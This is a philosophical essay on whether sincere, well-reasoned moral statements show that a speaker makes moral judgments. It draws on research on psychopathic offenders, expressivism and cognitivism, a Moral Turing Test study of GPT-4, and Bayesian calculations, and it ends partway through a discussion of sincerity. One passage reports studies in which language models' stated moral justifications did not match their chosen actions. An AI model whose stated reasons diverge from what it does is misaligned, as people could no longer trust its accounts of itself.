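# Whether Sincere Moral Statements and Skilled Moral Reasoning Show That a Speaker Makes Moral Judgments

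## What a moral judgment is and what would count as evidence of one

A moral judgment is the state of mind that people normally express when they call an act, a person or a practice morally right or wrong. Suppose a customer notices that he was given fifty dollars too much in change and leaves with it, and someone says, "It was wrong of him to keep the money." Listeners will usually conclude that she has judged the act wrong, especially if she seems sincere and can explain why. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how far that inference holds, partly because they disagree about what a moral judgment consists of. They have also studied or imagined speakers who can make such a statement and give good reasons for it, but who apparently lack much of the psychology that underlies it in other people.

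The sentence could come from any of four sources. An ordinary shopper says it on her way out of the store; what happened annoys her, and she would have handed the money back. An amoralist, a figure philosophers imagine for the sake of argument, also says it. She accepts that keeping the money was wrong and follows the reasons, but does not care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) says that she "seemingly" makes moral judgments, because people dispute whether she really makes any. A manipulative offender says it to a parole board, having worked out what the board wants to hear. A language model outputs it when a user types in the story and asks for an opinion, along with a fluent paragraph about honesty and the cashier who will have to cover the shortfall.

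The shopper clearly seems to have judged something to be wrong. The offender seems not to have, but his case is less certain, because a man can say something because it may get him out of prison and also believe it.

Offenders of this sort raise the question of psychopathy, a clinical construct that includes lack of remorse, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Clinicians score it by degree on a checklist. The main one, the PCL-R, grew out of criteria that the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley set out in the mid-twentieth century. Cleckley compared the condition to colorblindness and wrote of one patient that he "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands." Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, traces how this supposed inability to make moral judgments became a hallmark of the disorder, and argues that the experimental support for it is mixed at best. Larsen,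 in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, likewise reports that researchers are abandoning theories that an emotional disorder impairs psychopaths' moral judgments, because studies find judgments that seem proper. We therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether an offender judges anything to be wrong.

The everyday inference from the sentence to the judgment packs together five steps:

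1. Matching verdict: the speaker applies "wrong" where other people would apply it.
2. Sincerity: she means what she says.
3. Reasoning: she can pick out what made the act wrong, carry the principle over to a new case and answer an objection.
4. Attitude: her mind relates to the matter in the right way, by believing it or disapproving of it, say, and not by merely supposing it.
5. Content: what she believes or disapproves of concerns moral wrongness and not law, custom, taste or risk.

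A listener can observe a speaker's verdict and reasoning, but not the speaker's attitude or its content, which are what the listener wants to know about. Sincerity is harder to classify, because calling a speaker sincere can mean that her words match her state of mind, or only that they match what she believes her state of mind to be. A speaker who is mistaken about herself can be sincere in the second, weaker sense without having the judgment she reports.

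### Attitude and content

Kriegel, in *Moral Judgment and the Content-Attitude Distinction*, notes that philosophers sometimes use "moral judgment" for a mental state and sometimes for an utterance. Separate terms avoid this ambiguity. A moral statement is an utterance that applies a moral word such as "wrong" to an act, person or practice. A moral judgment is the state of mind that such a statement normally expresses. The offender, if he is lying, makes the statement without the judgment, while a shopper who seethes in silence makes the judgment without stating it.

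A state of mind has a content, which is what it is about, and an attitude, which is the way the mind relates to that content. People can have different attitudes toward the same content. One person may believe that the cashier will notice, another may hope so, and a third may dread it.

Suppose four people each say that it was wrong of him to keep the money. Ruth saw it happen and believes that it was wrong. Her state of mind has moral content, and she holds that content in the way a judgment requires.

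A person can reason from a moral claim without judging it to be true. A student in a seminar might suppose that it was wrong of a man to keep some money, and infer that it was wrong of him to spend it too, without deciding whether keeping it was wrong. Roskies (2006) discusses a similar example in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, in which a person accepts that if enslaving human beings is wrong then so is selling them. She can accept this conditional without deciding whether selling them is wrong. Similarly, a visitor who calls an act wrong may only be expressing a belief about what the locals call wrong, which philosophers call an inverted-commas use of the word.

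The customer's friend, who was with him in the store, says that it was wrong and lies awake worrying about the security camera. His fear is as real an attitude as Ruth's belief, but it is a fear of being punished, and he will sleep if he learns that the camera was off.

The last speaker is a tourist who reads the sentence aloud from a phrasebook in a language she does not know. She neither understands the sentence's content nor has any attitude toward it.

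These cases make it look as though wrongness always belongs to the content. Kriegel argues that it can belong to the attitude instead, and he starts from fear. Being afraid of flying and believing that flying is dangerous are different states, and a person can have either without the other. Both evaluate flying as dangerous. In the belief, danger is part of what the person represents. In the fear she represents only the flying, and the danger lies in how she represents it, which is why a creature with no concept of danger can still be afraid. Kriegel writes the contrast with the attitude in front and the content in angle brackets:

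- The belief: represents-as-true ‹flying is dangerous›
- The fear: represents-as-dangerous ‹flying›

He then treats guilt the same way. Someone who has lied to a friend may believe that the lie was wrong and may also feel guilty about it. Her belief represents-as-true ‹the lie was wrong›, while her guilt represents-as-wrong ‹the lie›.

If Kriegel is right, we need to understand "moral content" broadly. A state has moral content when it is about moral wrongness, whether the wrongness is part of what the person represents or of how she represents it. Otherwise guilt and indignation would be wrongly grouped with the friend's fear of the camera.

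Kriegel's account also implies that a sincere denial that an act was wrong would not prove that the speaker makes no moral judgment, just as a sincere affirmation might not prove that she makes one. He describes a happily married person who has agreed with her partner to open the marriage for a year, sleeps with someone else and wakes up full of guilt. She does not endorse the guilt, which she regards as a leftover of an emotional setup that no longer serves her. On Kriegel's account, she evaluates the act as wrong through her guilt but does not believe it was wrong, because she would form that belief by endorsing the feeling. Asked whether she did anything wrong, she could sincerely answer no.

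One could reply that only beliefs should be called "judgments." Kriegel treats this as a question of terminology, provided everyone agrees that people can evaluate things morally through emotion as well as belief. That seems fair for a theory of how the mind evaluates. The distinction matters more when inferring someone's mental states from their words, because what people assert is a more direct guide to what they believe than to what they feel.

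### Four views about the judgment

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs. According to expressivism, a moral statement expresses a practical attitude such as disapproval, much as "the register is fifty dollars short" expresses a belief. Van Roojen (2015) writes in *Expressivism* that expressivists see simple moral sentences as conventional devices for expressing attitudes for or against something. Because the device is conventional, the offender can utter a sentence that is normally used to express disapproval while disapproving of nothing. So on either view, a person can make a moral statement without making the moral judgment.

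Philosophers once distinguished cognitivists from noncognitivists by whether they thought moral claims could be true or false. Harold (2012), in *Cognitivism, Non-Cognitivism, and Skepticism about Folk Psychology*, explains that this test no longer works because some theorists with a minimal notion of truth allow a moral claim to be true without taking it to express a belief. The remaining question is largely about psychology, and it is often framed in terms of direction of fit, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*. A belief that does not match the world ought to change, whereas a person whose desire does not match the world wants the world to change. Kriegel adds that beliefs serve mainly in inference, while noncognitive states (those that are not belief-like) serve mainly to motivate.

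The camps overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, many current noncognitivists allow that moral judgments express beliefs in a secondary way. Kriegel is a pluralist who holds that some moral judgments are beliefs and others are emotions.

Motivational internalism and motivational externalism address the separate question of how moral judgment is connected to motivation. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts a loose connection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a person who judges it right to do something is ordinarily motivated to do it, and if she changes her mind, her motivation ordinarily changes too. Internalists hold that making a moral judgment necessarily involves some motivation, at least under certain conditions, such as the person being rational. Externalists hold that the connection is contingent,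 since most people care about doing right but someone who does not care can still make moral judgments.

Bromwich (2013) states internalism as a claim about sincere judgment and points out that it is neutral on what the judgment is. Necessarily, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I will be motivated to do it, whether my judgment is a belief or a practical attitude. A cognitivist can therefore take either side. Expressivists have a shorter road to internalism, because a practical attitude such as disapproval already moves the person who has it. (Bernard Williams's "internalism about reasons" is another doctrine altogether. It concerns when a person has a reason to act.)

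The attitude a speaker must have to make a moral judgment depends on the theory. A cognitivist looks for belief, while an expressivist looks for disapproval or a similar attitude. An internalist of either kind also looks for a motive. An externalist does not, so the amoralist, who says what is right but has no motivation to do it, can still count as making moral judgments. This is why debates over whether moral judgments must motivate so often focus on her.

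### Two meanings of "show"

Whether a sincere, well-argued moral statement shows that the speaker has made a moral judgment depends on what "show" means. Under an evidential criterion, the statement makes it more likely that the speaker has made one, while under a constitutive criterion, sincerely making and defending the statement is all there is to making a moral judgment.

A wedding ring is good evidence of a marriage, but wearing one is not part of being married, since a couple who lose their rings are still married. The ring is evidence because, in most places, married people wear one much more often than unmarried people do. It is weak evidence backstage at a theater, where unmarried actors may wear rings as part of a costume.

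The same reasoning applies to moral statements, and it has a simple mathematical form. Let E be the evidence, say a sincere-sounding and well-argued moral statement, and let J be the hypothesis that the speaker has made the judgment. The strength of E is the ratio

P(E | J) / P(E | not J),

that is, how probable the statement is if she has made the judgment, divided by how probable it is if she has not. Multiplying the prior odds of J by this ratio gives the odds after hearing her. Some invented numbers show how much depends on the denominator. Suppose that, among shoppers chatting about the customer, 90 percent of those who judge the act wrong would say so convincingly, and only 10 percent of the others would. The ratio is 9, and a listener who began at even odds should end up 90 percent confident. At a parole hearing the applicants who judge nothing wrong have a strong motive to say the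 same words, and some have a talent for it. If 80 percent of them would manage it, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and even odds rise only to about 53 percent.

The sentence is the same in the store and at the hearing. A criterion can therefore be very good evidence of moral judgment in one population and still fail as an account of what a moral judgment is. The failure becomes apparent when someone applies the criterion to speakers who can meet it in another way.

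Language models are a clear candidate for such speakers, since their developers train them on human moral talk. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that people can rate models' moral justifications as highly as those of professional ethicists, or higher. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports on 13 models whose answers to moral dilemmas fell overwhelmingly into the "post-conventional" stages, the top of a scale that psychologists devised for human moral development, whereas humans show nearly the opposite distribution. The models' size made no difference, and in some of them the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The paper proposes, as an inference from correlations, that alignment training (the tuning of a model toward approved behavior) teaches the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. If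 that is right, a high stage on this scale is weak evidence that a model makes moral judgments, though it may be stronger evidence about a person. The result does not rule out that the models make moral judgments.

Constitutive criteria have the opposite weakness because they can be correct but of little use to an observer. If a moral judgment is a certain kind of disapproval, a listener has to establish that the speaker disapproves in that way, and she has only words, behavior and perhaps some measurements to go on. A constitutive criterion can also decide a case before anyone collects evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to produce judgments that suit the context. It then considers reserving the term for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility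 and concern for others, and concludes that current models have no moral competence in this stronger sense, a conclusion that depends largely on the definition.

Roskies's dispute with the philosopher Michael Cholbi shows how easily the two kinds of criterion are confused. It concerns patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, who answer moral questions as other people do but seem unmoved by their answers. Cholbi proposed that a person believes something only if she behaves as people who believe it characteristically do, and so he doubted that the patients have the moral beliefs they profess. Roskies replied that people who share a belief behave in countless ways, and may behave as if they believed the opposite when they are lying or forgetful, so no pattern of behavior can be necessary for the belief. She asks researchers to give the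 patients' words the same weight as anyone else's unless they have an independent reason for distrust, but she does not claim that words alone are decisive. The patients' lack of motivation could be such a reason only if moral belief requires motivation, which is the claim Roskies used the patients to test.

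## What matching moral verdicts can show

The simplest way to find out whether someone makes moral judgments is to compare her verdicts with those of people who do. She passes if she and they call the same acts wrong. An examiner can apply this test without any theory of what a moral judgment is, and in the same way to a prisoner, a child or a computer program.

The examiner still has to decide whose verdicts set the standard and how much disagreement to allow, since ordinary people disagree about many moral questions. She also needs cases that a person without moral judgment would probably get wrong. Almost anyone who can speak will say that it is wrong to push a child off a swing, so agreement about that case is almost useless as a test. Psychologists have looked for such cases mainly by studying people in prisons and secure hospitals.

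### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

The best-known test, the moral/conventional task, comes from research on children. An examiner describes a series of transgressions and asks, among other things, whether each would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it. Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three answer in a consistent pattern. They accept that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but they insist that hitting and pulling hair are wrong whatever the teacher says. The matching criterion requires only that most people sort the acts in the same way. It does not depend on whether independence from authority is what makes a rule moral, which is a dispute about moral content.

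In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to adults in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, they struggled to tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, and the result became very influential. Levy notes that the sample was small and that its members tended to call every transgression unacceptable, no matter who permitted it. They therefore gave the same verdict as other people on hitting, but condemned acts like talking in class too firmly.

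A lack of empathy is a common explanation, but it fits the errors poorly. On this account, a person who does not feel for the victim fails to see that the victim's pain is a reason not to hit, whatever a teacher says. Such a person would be expected to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher can permit. A patient who cannot tell the two apart but hopes to look reformed has a motive to make the opposite mistake and condemn everything.

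Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), add two doubts. The adults heard scenarios designed for children, so nobody knows how they would have done on adult ones. And juveniles with psychopathic tendencies treated most transgressions as permissible, whereas the adults were too strict. It is hard to see why one emotional deficit would cause both errors.

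If the adults were condemning everything to make a good impression, a forced-choice test could take that option away. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave such a test to 109 incarcerated offenders, whose psychopathy ranged from low to high, and to a comparison group of healthy people outside prison. Participants had to classify each transgression they read about as moral or conventional, so an offender gained nothing by calling every act a moral wrong. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some narrower components of psychopathy did, as did IQ.

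The three researchers concluded that the data were insufficient to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. This is weaker than concluding that they do know. The link with IQ also suggests that participants can do well partly because they are good at tests. An offender who sorts "hitting a waiter" under moral wrongs may hold that view himself, or he may be correctly reporting that society holds it. Neither the traditional questions nor a forced choice alone can distinguish between these possibilities.

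### Dilemmas and accidents

Moral dilemmas are harder to pass by reciting a rule than a question like whether one may hit a waiter, because they have no approved answer. Cima and colleagues used 21 of them, including the familiar runaway trolley cases. In an impersonal dilemma, someone causes harm from a distance, for instance by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley away from five men and toward one. In a personal dilemma, someone has to inflict the harm physically, for instance by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

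The participants were Dutch men: 14 offenders with high scores on the psychopathy checklist, 23 other offenders from the same forensic hospital, and 35 men with no criminal record. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the groups did not differ reliably on either kind. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol had risen in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues inferred that a person does not need normal emotional responses to judge dilemmas as others do, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

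The small sample and the pattern of answers both weaken this inference. With 14 people in the key group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. By a rough calculation, comparing 14 people with 35 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is large by the standards of psychology. The three groups' answers also weren't identical. The psychopathic offenders accepted the harm more often on average in eight of the eleven personal dilemmas where it would benefit other people, and in four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Individuals varied so much, though, that none of these differences was statistically reliable.

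The other problem is that the question was "Would you?", and a man can say that he would push the stranger and also think it wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, distinguished what people would choose from what they judge, and linked psychopathic traits only to the choices. If that is right, the Dutch wording should have made a difference easier to find, so the null result is a little more impressive than it looks, though it still only concerns what men say they would do.

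The clearest mismatch comes from an experiment on accidents. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, gave 48 short scenarios to inmates of a medium-security prison in Wisconsin, all of them white men. In one, Grace spoons white powder from a container into a friend's coffee. The experimenters varied whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and whether it really is sugar or poison. When she believes it is sugar and her friend dies, she has caused an accident. When she believes it is poison and her friend is fine, she has attempted a murder. Inmates rated each act from 1, morally forbidden, to 7, morally acceptable. These are the average ratings:

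| Intention and outcome | 25 non-psychopathic inmates | 20 psychopathic inmates |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral intention, no harm | 6.02 | 6.17 |
| Neutral intention, harm (accident) | 3.84 | 4.63 |
| Harmful intention, no harm (attempt) | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Harmful intention, harm | 1.40 | 1.37 |

The groups' verdicts are almost identical in three of the four rows. If the experimenters had left out the accidents, they would have reported a near-perfect match. Young and colleagues had predicted that accidents would be the exception. Most people feel conflicted when they read about Grace's accident, because she meant no harm but her friend is dead. If psychopathic inmates react less to the death, they should base their verdict mainly on her innocent intention and judge her more leniently.

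The evidence for this is suggestive. When the groups are compared person by person, their difference on accidents falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold for significance (a *t* of 1.9, where samples of this size require about 2.0), though the broader statistical test supported the predicted pattern. The difference is much more consistent across scenarios, with the psychopathic inmates giving the more lenient average rating on 37 of the 48. A further 19 inmates with intermediate psychopathy scores rated accidents much as the non-psychopathic group did, so the difference seems confined to the top of the scale.

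It is also not obvious that the lenient inmates are mistaken. Grace had good reason to trust a container labeled "sugar." Young and colleagues acknowledge that people call such acts somewhat wrong even when full forgiveness would be warranted in theory. A philosopher who thinks blame should depend only on what someone intended or could have foreseen would agree with the psychopathic inmates, and nobody would doubt that she makes moral judgments. The matching criterion cannot distinguish her principled dissent from a failure to react to a death.

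### The studies taken together

With samples this small, single studies will disagree by chance. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 27 samples with 4,376 participants in total. It covers sacrificial dilemmas and questionnaires in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which typically ask people to rank the reasons that bear on a dilemma. It does not cover the moral/conventional task.

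The overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was .14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .06 to .22. It was .16 for dilemmas and .10 for the reasoning measures, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A correlation of .14 is too weak to identify psychopaths by their answers. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of people in the half of the population higher in psychopathy would give more atypical answers than the median person, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship.

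Even this estimate may be too high. The published samples averaged .18 and the unpublished ones .03, although the difference was not quite significant. Single samples ranged from −.41 to .67, a far wider spread than chance alone would produce. The result also depends heavily on what the researchers counted as atypical. They scored a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of moral deficit, but a convinced utilitarian would give the same answer, and Marshall and colleagues remark that on some definitions that answer is more rational.

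In a separate analysis of a questionnaire about which considerations people find morally relevant, people higher in psychopathy gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26) and somewhat less to fairness, purity and authority. There was no reliable difference for loyalty to one's group. The questionnaire measures what people say they care about when they judge, and people without any disorder differ on that too. Political liberals and conservatives, for example, answer the same questionnaire differently.

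Studies may disagree partly because they treat psychopathy as a single thing. The checklist has four facets: interpersonal traits such as glib charm, shallow emotion, an impulsive way of life, and antisocial conduct. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes how these facets relate in contrasting ways to people's choices in dilemmas. If one facet makes sacrificing a person more likely and another makes it less likely, the two effects can cancel out in the total score. This would also explain the forced-choice result, where some components predicted performance and the total did not. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of such differences in their pooled data, but they had too few studies to rule them out.

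The kind of harm may matter as well. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, objected that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and do not isolate judgments about causing someone distress. In their community samples, psychopathy affected judgments about frightening people but had little effect on judgments about physically hurting them. Together with the accident study, this suggests that psychopaths' verdicts differ from other people's in particular kinds of case and match them in nearly all others. Little evidence now supports the old claim that psychopaths simply cannot tell right from wrong.

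### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the idea to morality in 2000. In their Moral Turing Test, human judges compare a machine's moral discourse with a person's and try to tell which is which. If they cannot, the machine counts as morally intelligent on at least some definitions.

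Allen and his coauthors saw that a machine could fail this test by being more moral than the person, so they proposed a comparative version. The judges say which set of responses is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran a simplified form of both versions on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They took ten transgressions from the earlier work on offenders and the moral/conventional task: five moral, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five conventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and trained raters picked the best answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers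 kept its first answer to each.

A sample of 286 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, then read the ten pairs. Nobody had yet told them that a machine had written any of the responses, and only seven guessed it. For each pair, they said which response they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and so on, or that they had no preference. They favored GPT-4 on most of these questions, but it had no reliable advantage for compassion, emotion or lack of bias.

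The lead was consistent across participants but modest. On a scale from −10 (the participant always preferred the student) to 10 (the participant always preferred the machine), the median for overall quality was 1.4. (The researchers used the opposite signs.) The machine therefore passes by the comparative standard, and it was compared with the strongest of 68 students.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one response in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right 58 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The average was about 71 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so GPT-4 failed the original version of the test.

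When the researchers asked what had helped them identify GPT-4's answers, 70 percent of participants mentioned word choice and 70 percent mentioned length. Even after an instruction to keep them short, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. In comments on individual pairs, 68 percent of participants noted at least once that the machine's text was more rational or less emotional. On the robbery, for instance, the student wrote of a hard-working person losing his money to feed someone's addiction, while GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. The higher quality of GPT-4's answers may also have been a clue. Participants gave all their explanations after they knew that a machine was involved, so these may be rationalizations.

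The likely cues have little to do with whether GPT-4 makes moral judgments. A professor of ethics whose answers were mixed in with the students' would probably stand out for the same reasons. Nobody asked GPT-4 to write like a student, and Aharoni and colleagues say that judges might do worse if someone had. Failing to pass for human is therefore poor evidence that a speaker makes no moral judgments, and passing would mostly be evidence of good imitation. The comparative version only partly avoids the problem of style, since readers may mistake fluent prose for moral insight. The choice of undergraduates does not explain away the ratings, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reviews similar comparisons with professional ethicists.

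### Other routes to the same verdict

A speaker whose verdicts match may have learned the rules without accepting them. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the correlations are so small partly because psychopathic people know or can learn social norms and answer accordingly. They cite a remark from 1962 that such people "know the words, but not the music." Such an offender uses "wrong" in the inverted-commas sense introduced earlier.

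*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which researchers gave American online workers a set of dilemmas. They asked one group whether they personally found the action acceptable, and the other group whether society would. If people high in psychopathy misunderstand what society condemns, their answers should be equally unusual in both groups. If they fully understand it but have different standards of their own, their answers should be unusual only when the question is personal. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right, which counts against the view that psychopaths fully understand other people's morality and merely lack their own.

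Or the speaker may want to please the examiner, as prisoners and patients have obvious reasons to do. In research on juvenile offenders described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, those with psychopathic traits gave abnormal answers across a broad range of moral concerns, whereas adults with such traits do not. The researchers could not tell whether moral reasoning matures with age or the adults have become better at presenting themselves.

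Cima and colleagues tried to guard against lying by adding a questionnaire with blunt items, such as how important it is not to steal. The three groups also did about equally well on this. But an inmate willing to lie about a trolley case could also lie about stealing, where the approved answer is easier to spot. The accident study is more helpful because an inmate who wanted to seem morally upright would probably judge harshly across the board, and the psychopathic inmates stood out by being lenient. They may have been trying to impress and misjudged what the experimenters wanted to hear, but it seems more likely that they said what they thought.

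When a language model's moral verdicts match people's, the main explanation other than moral judgment is imitation. A model that learned only how people talk about right and wrong from its training text would still agree with them most of the time, so we should expect agreement whether or not the model makes moral judgments. Learning verdicts from people does not settle whether it makes them, since children also learn their first verdicts that way.

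All three possibilities support a general objection to treating agreement as proof of an intact moral capacity. Cleckley's comparison with colorblindness illustrates the objection. A colorblind driver cannot tell red from green, yet he stops at every red light because he has learned that red is the top light. An observer who compared his stops with those of other drivers would find perfect agreement and conclude that his color vision was normal. Two people can likewise reach the same moral verdicts in different ways.

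Some evidence suggests that psychopathic people reach their moral verdicts by a different process. Cima and colleagues discuss a brain-imaging study in which Glenn and others gave similar dilemmas to people outside prison with high psychopathy scores. Their verdicts resembled other people's, but they had less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other negative emotions, and more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports deliberate reasoning. One study of this kind cannot establish what role this activity played, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were working out by reflection what other people feel.

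If pressed too far, the objection would undermine our confidence that anyone makes moral judgments. Nobody has checked how her neighbor reaches his moral verdicts, and healthy people may use several processes. We take his agreement at face value because we have no particular reason to suspect a substitute for moral judgment. A defender of the criterion can therefore accept that agreement does not reveal the process behind it, and ask for cases in which different processes should produce different verdicts. A colorblind driver who relies on the position of the lamps can be detected at a signal where they are side by side. Accidents may be such cases for psychopathy, because a person who follows the rule "blame bad intentions" will judge an accidental death differently from someone who is also shaken by it.

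If the verdicts still agreed on a wide range of unfamiliar cases, it would be unreasonable to deny that the speaker can tell right from wrong, in the sense that he can reliably classify acts. Whether classifying an act as wrong amounts to judging it wrong depends on his attitude, which the verdicts do not show.

### How much a match is worth

Some invented numbers show how far verdicts can take an observer. Suppose that people who make moral judgments give the expected answer to a test question 95 percent of the time, and mere imitators 90 percent of the time. As at the parole hearing, the strength of the evidence is a ratio, which for one match comes to:

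0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06.

An observer who began at even odds should be only 51 percent confident that the speaker makes moral judgments after seeing a matching verdict. A mismatch is more informative. Judges give an unexpected answer 5 percent of the time and imitators 10 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and her confidence should drop from 50 to 33 percent.

If the questions are independent of one another, she can multiply the ratios. Starting from even odds each time, she gets:

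| Answers | Combined ratio | Confidence that the speaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 match | 1.06 | 51% |
| 10 matches | 1.7 | 63% |
| 48 matches | 13.4 | 93% |
| 46 matches, 2 mismatches | 3.0 | 75% |

The accident study has 48 scenarios. A perfect score would be strong evidence that a speaker makes moral judgments, but on these numbers a genuine judge would get one less than 9 percent of the time. She would be expected to make about two mistakes, and a score with two mistakes lowers the confidence to 75 percent.

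Independence means that, once we know whether the speaker is a judge or an imitator, her answer to one question doesn't help us predict her answer to the next. Real test questions are rarely like that. If ten questions are all about one person hitting another, an imitator who has picked up the rule against hitting will get all ten right, and one who hasn't will get most of them wrong. After one match, we might give an imitator a 99 percent chance of matching on the second question and a judge a 99.5 percent chance. The second match then multiplies the odds by 0.995 / 0.99, or about 1.005, rather than 1.06. In the extreme case, where the first answer fixes all the others, ten matches count as one and leave the observer 51 percent confident that the speaker is a judge. If the questions fall into two clusters of five, the ten matches count as two and leave the observer 53 percent confident.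 So a long list of agreements can be very weak evidence even when it looks overwhelming, especially with a language model, which may have learned the common pattern behind hundreds of questions at once.

A better way to improve a test is therefore to find a question on which judges and imitators differ, rather than to add more questions of the same sort. Suppose judges give the expected answer to a hard question only 80 percent of the time, but imitators give it only 40 percent of the time. A match on that question has a ratio of 2, which makes it as much evidence as about thirteen independent matches on the easy questions.

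In the research on offenders, the accident scenarios come closest to such a question, but they are not very close. The two groups of inmates differed by 0.8 points on average, while ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the psychopathic inmates judged accidents more harshly than the average inmate in the other group.

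## What sincerity adds

A speaker who gives matching verdicts may hold the views she states or may only have learned to state them. If she means what she says, she is not just giving the examiner the expected answer.

The usual account of sincerity comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1969 paired each kind of speech act with a state of mind. On this view, as set out in Eriksson's *Straight talk* (2009), asserting something expresses a belief, promising expresses an intention, and thanking expresses gratitude. The act is sincere if the speaker has the state it expresses, which is known as the sincerity condition. If a man saw Jane steal a car but says that John stole it, he expresses a belief he doesn't have, so his assertion is insincere.

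The link between assertion and belief also shows up in a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining" sounds absurd, although it isn't a contradiction. It can rain without my believing it, and someone else could truthfully say of me, "It's raining, but he doesn't believe it." Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, explains the absurdity by arguing that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to believing it, although she doesn't assert that she believes it. If she then denies the belief, she undercuts that commitment, and her audience can't tell what she was trying to do.

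If moral statements are ordinary assertions, a speaker who sincerely says that the customer was wrong to keep the money believes that he was wrong. For a cognitivist, that belief is a moral judgment. But a listener still needs a way to find out whether the speaker is sincere.

### A dilemma about sincerity

On Sear­le's account, a sincere speaker must have the mental state she expresses, a condition which we can call strong sincerity. A strongly sincere moral statement guarantees a moral judgment, but only because the definition requires one. To check that the shopper is strongly sincere, a listener has to check whether she judges the act wrong, which is what he wanted to know.

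Alternatively, she may only have to believe that she has the state, which can be called weak sincerity. Eriksson quotes a version from the philosopher D. H. Mellor, in which a sincere speaker says what she believes she believes. A listener can investigate weak sincerity without first settling whether she has made the judgment, for example by checking whether she has a motive to deceive him or whether she tells her friends the same thing. The drawback is that she can believe she has the state when she doesn't.

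Two of Eriksson's examples separate the two kinds of sincerity. Michael says he likes cherries and believes it, but he doesn't like them. He is weakly sincere but strongly insincere. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but thinks she dislikes it. To get into an ice-cream factory and stop production, she tells the guards that she loves vanilla. She is trying to deceive them, but she is strongly sincere because she has the preference she expresses. Eriksson expects readers to disagree about which of the two is "really" sincere, and concludes that the word covers more than one idea.

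People can make Michael's mistake about morality too. For example, a man wants to belong to a group of friends who think eating meat is wrong, so he tells them, and himself, that he agrees. Whenever he starts going through the arguments, he finds them weak, so he has learned to stop early. He has deceived himself about what he believes.

Habit can have the same effect. A woman who grew up hearing that it is wrong to work on Sundays still says so, and she would be offended if someone suggested that she didn't mean it. Then a colleague asks whether he did wrong by working last Sunday, and she realizes that she hasn't believed it is wrong for years.

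The customer's friend might mistake his own fear of the security camera for moral conviction. He may think his conscience is keeping him awake and sincerely say that keeping the money was wrong, when he is only worried about being caught.

Such mistakes should be rarer if moral judgments are beliefs. Someone who wonders whether she believes an act was wrong usually thinks about the act, not her own mind. If she concludes that it was wrong, she now believes it, even if she had no opinion before. Disapproval doesn't follow so easily, at least if it involves feeling or motivation, because she may reach the same conclusion and feel nothing. The gap between weak sincerity and moral judgment is therefore probably wider on an expressivist view than on a cognitivist one.

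Some invented numbers show how this gap limits what a listener can learn. Suppose that 90 percent of speakers who believe they judge an act wrong really do, and that 20 percent of those who don't believe it judge the act wrong anyway, much as Sara likes vanilla. A listener who is 70 percent sure that a speaker is weakly sincere should give the judgment a probability of

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

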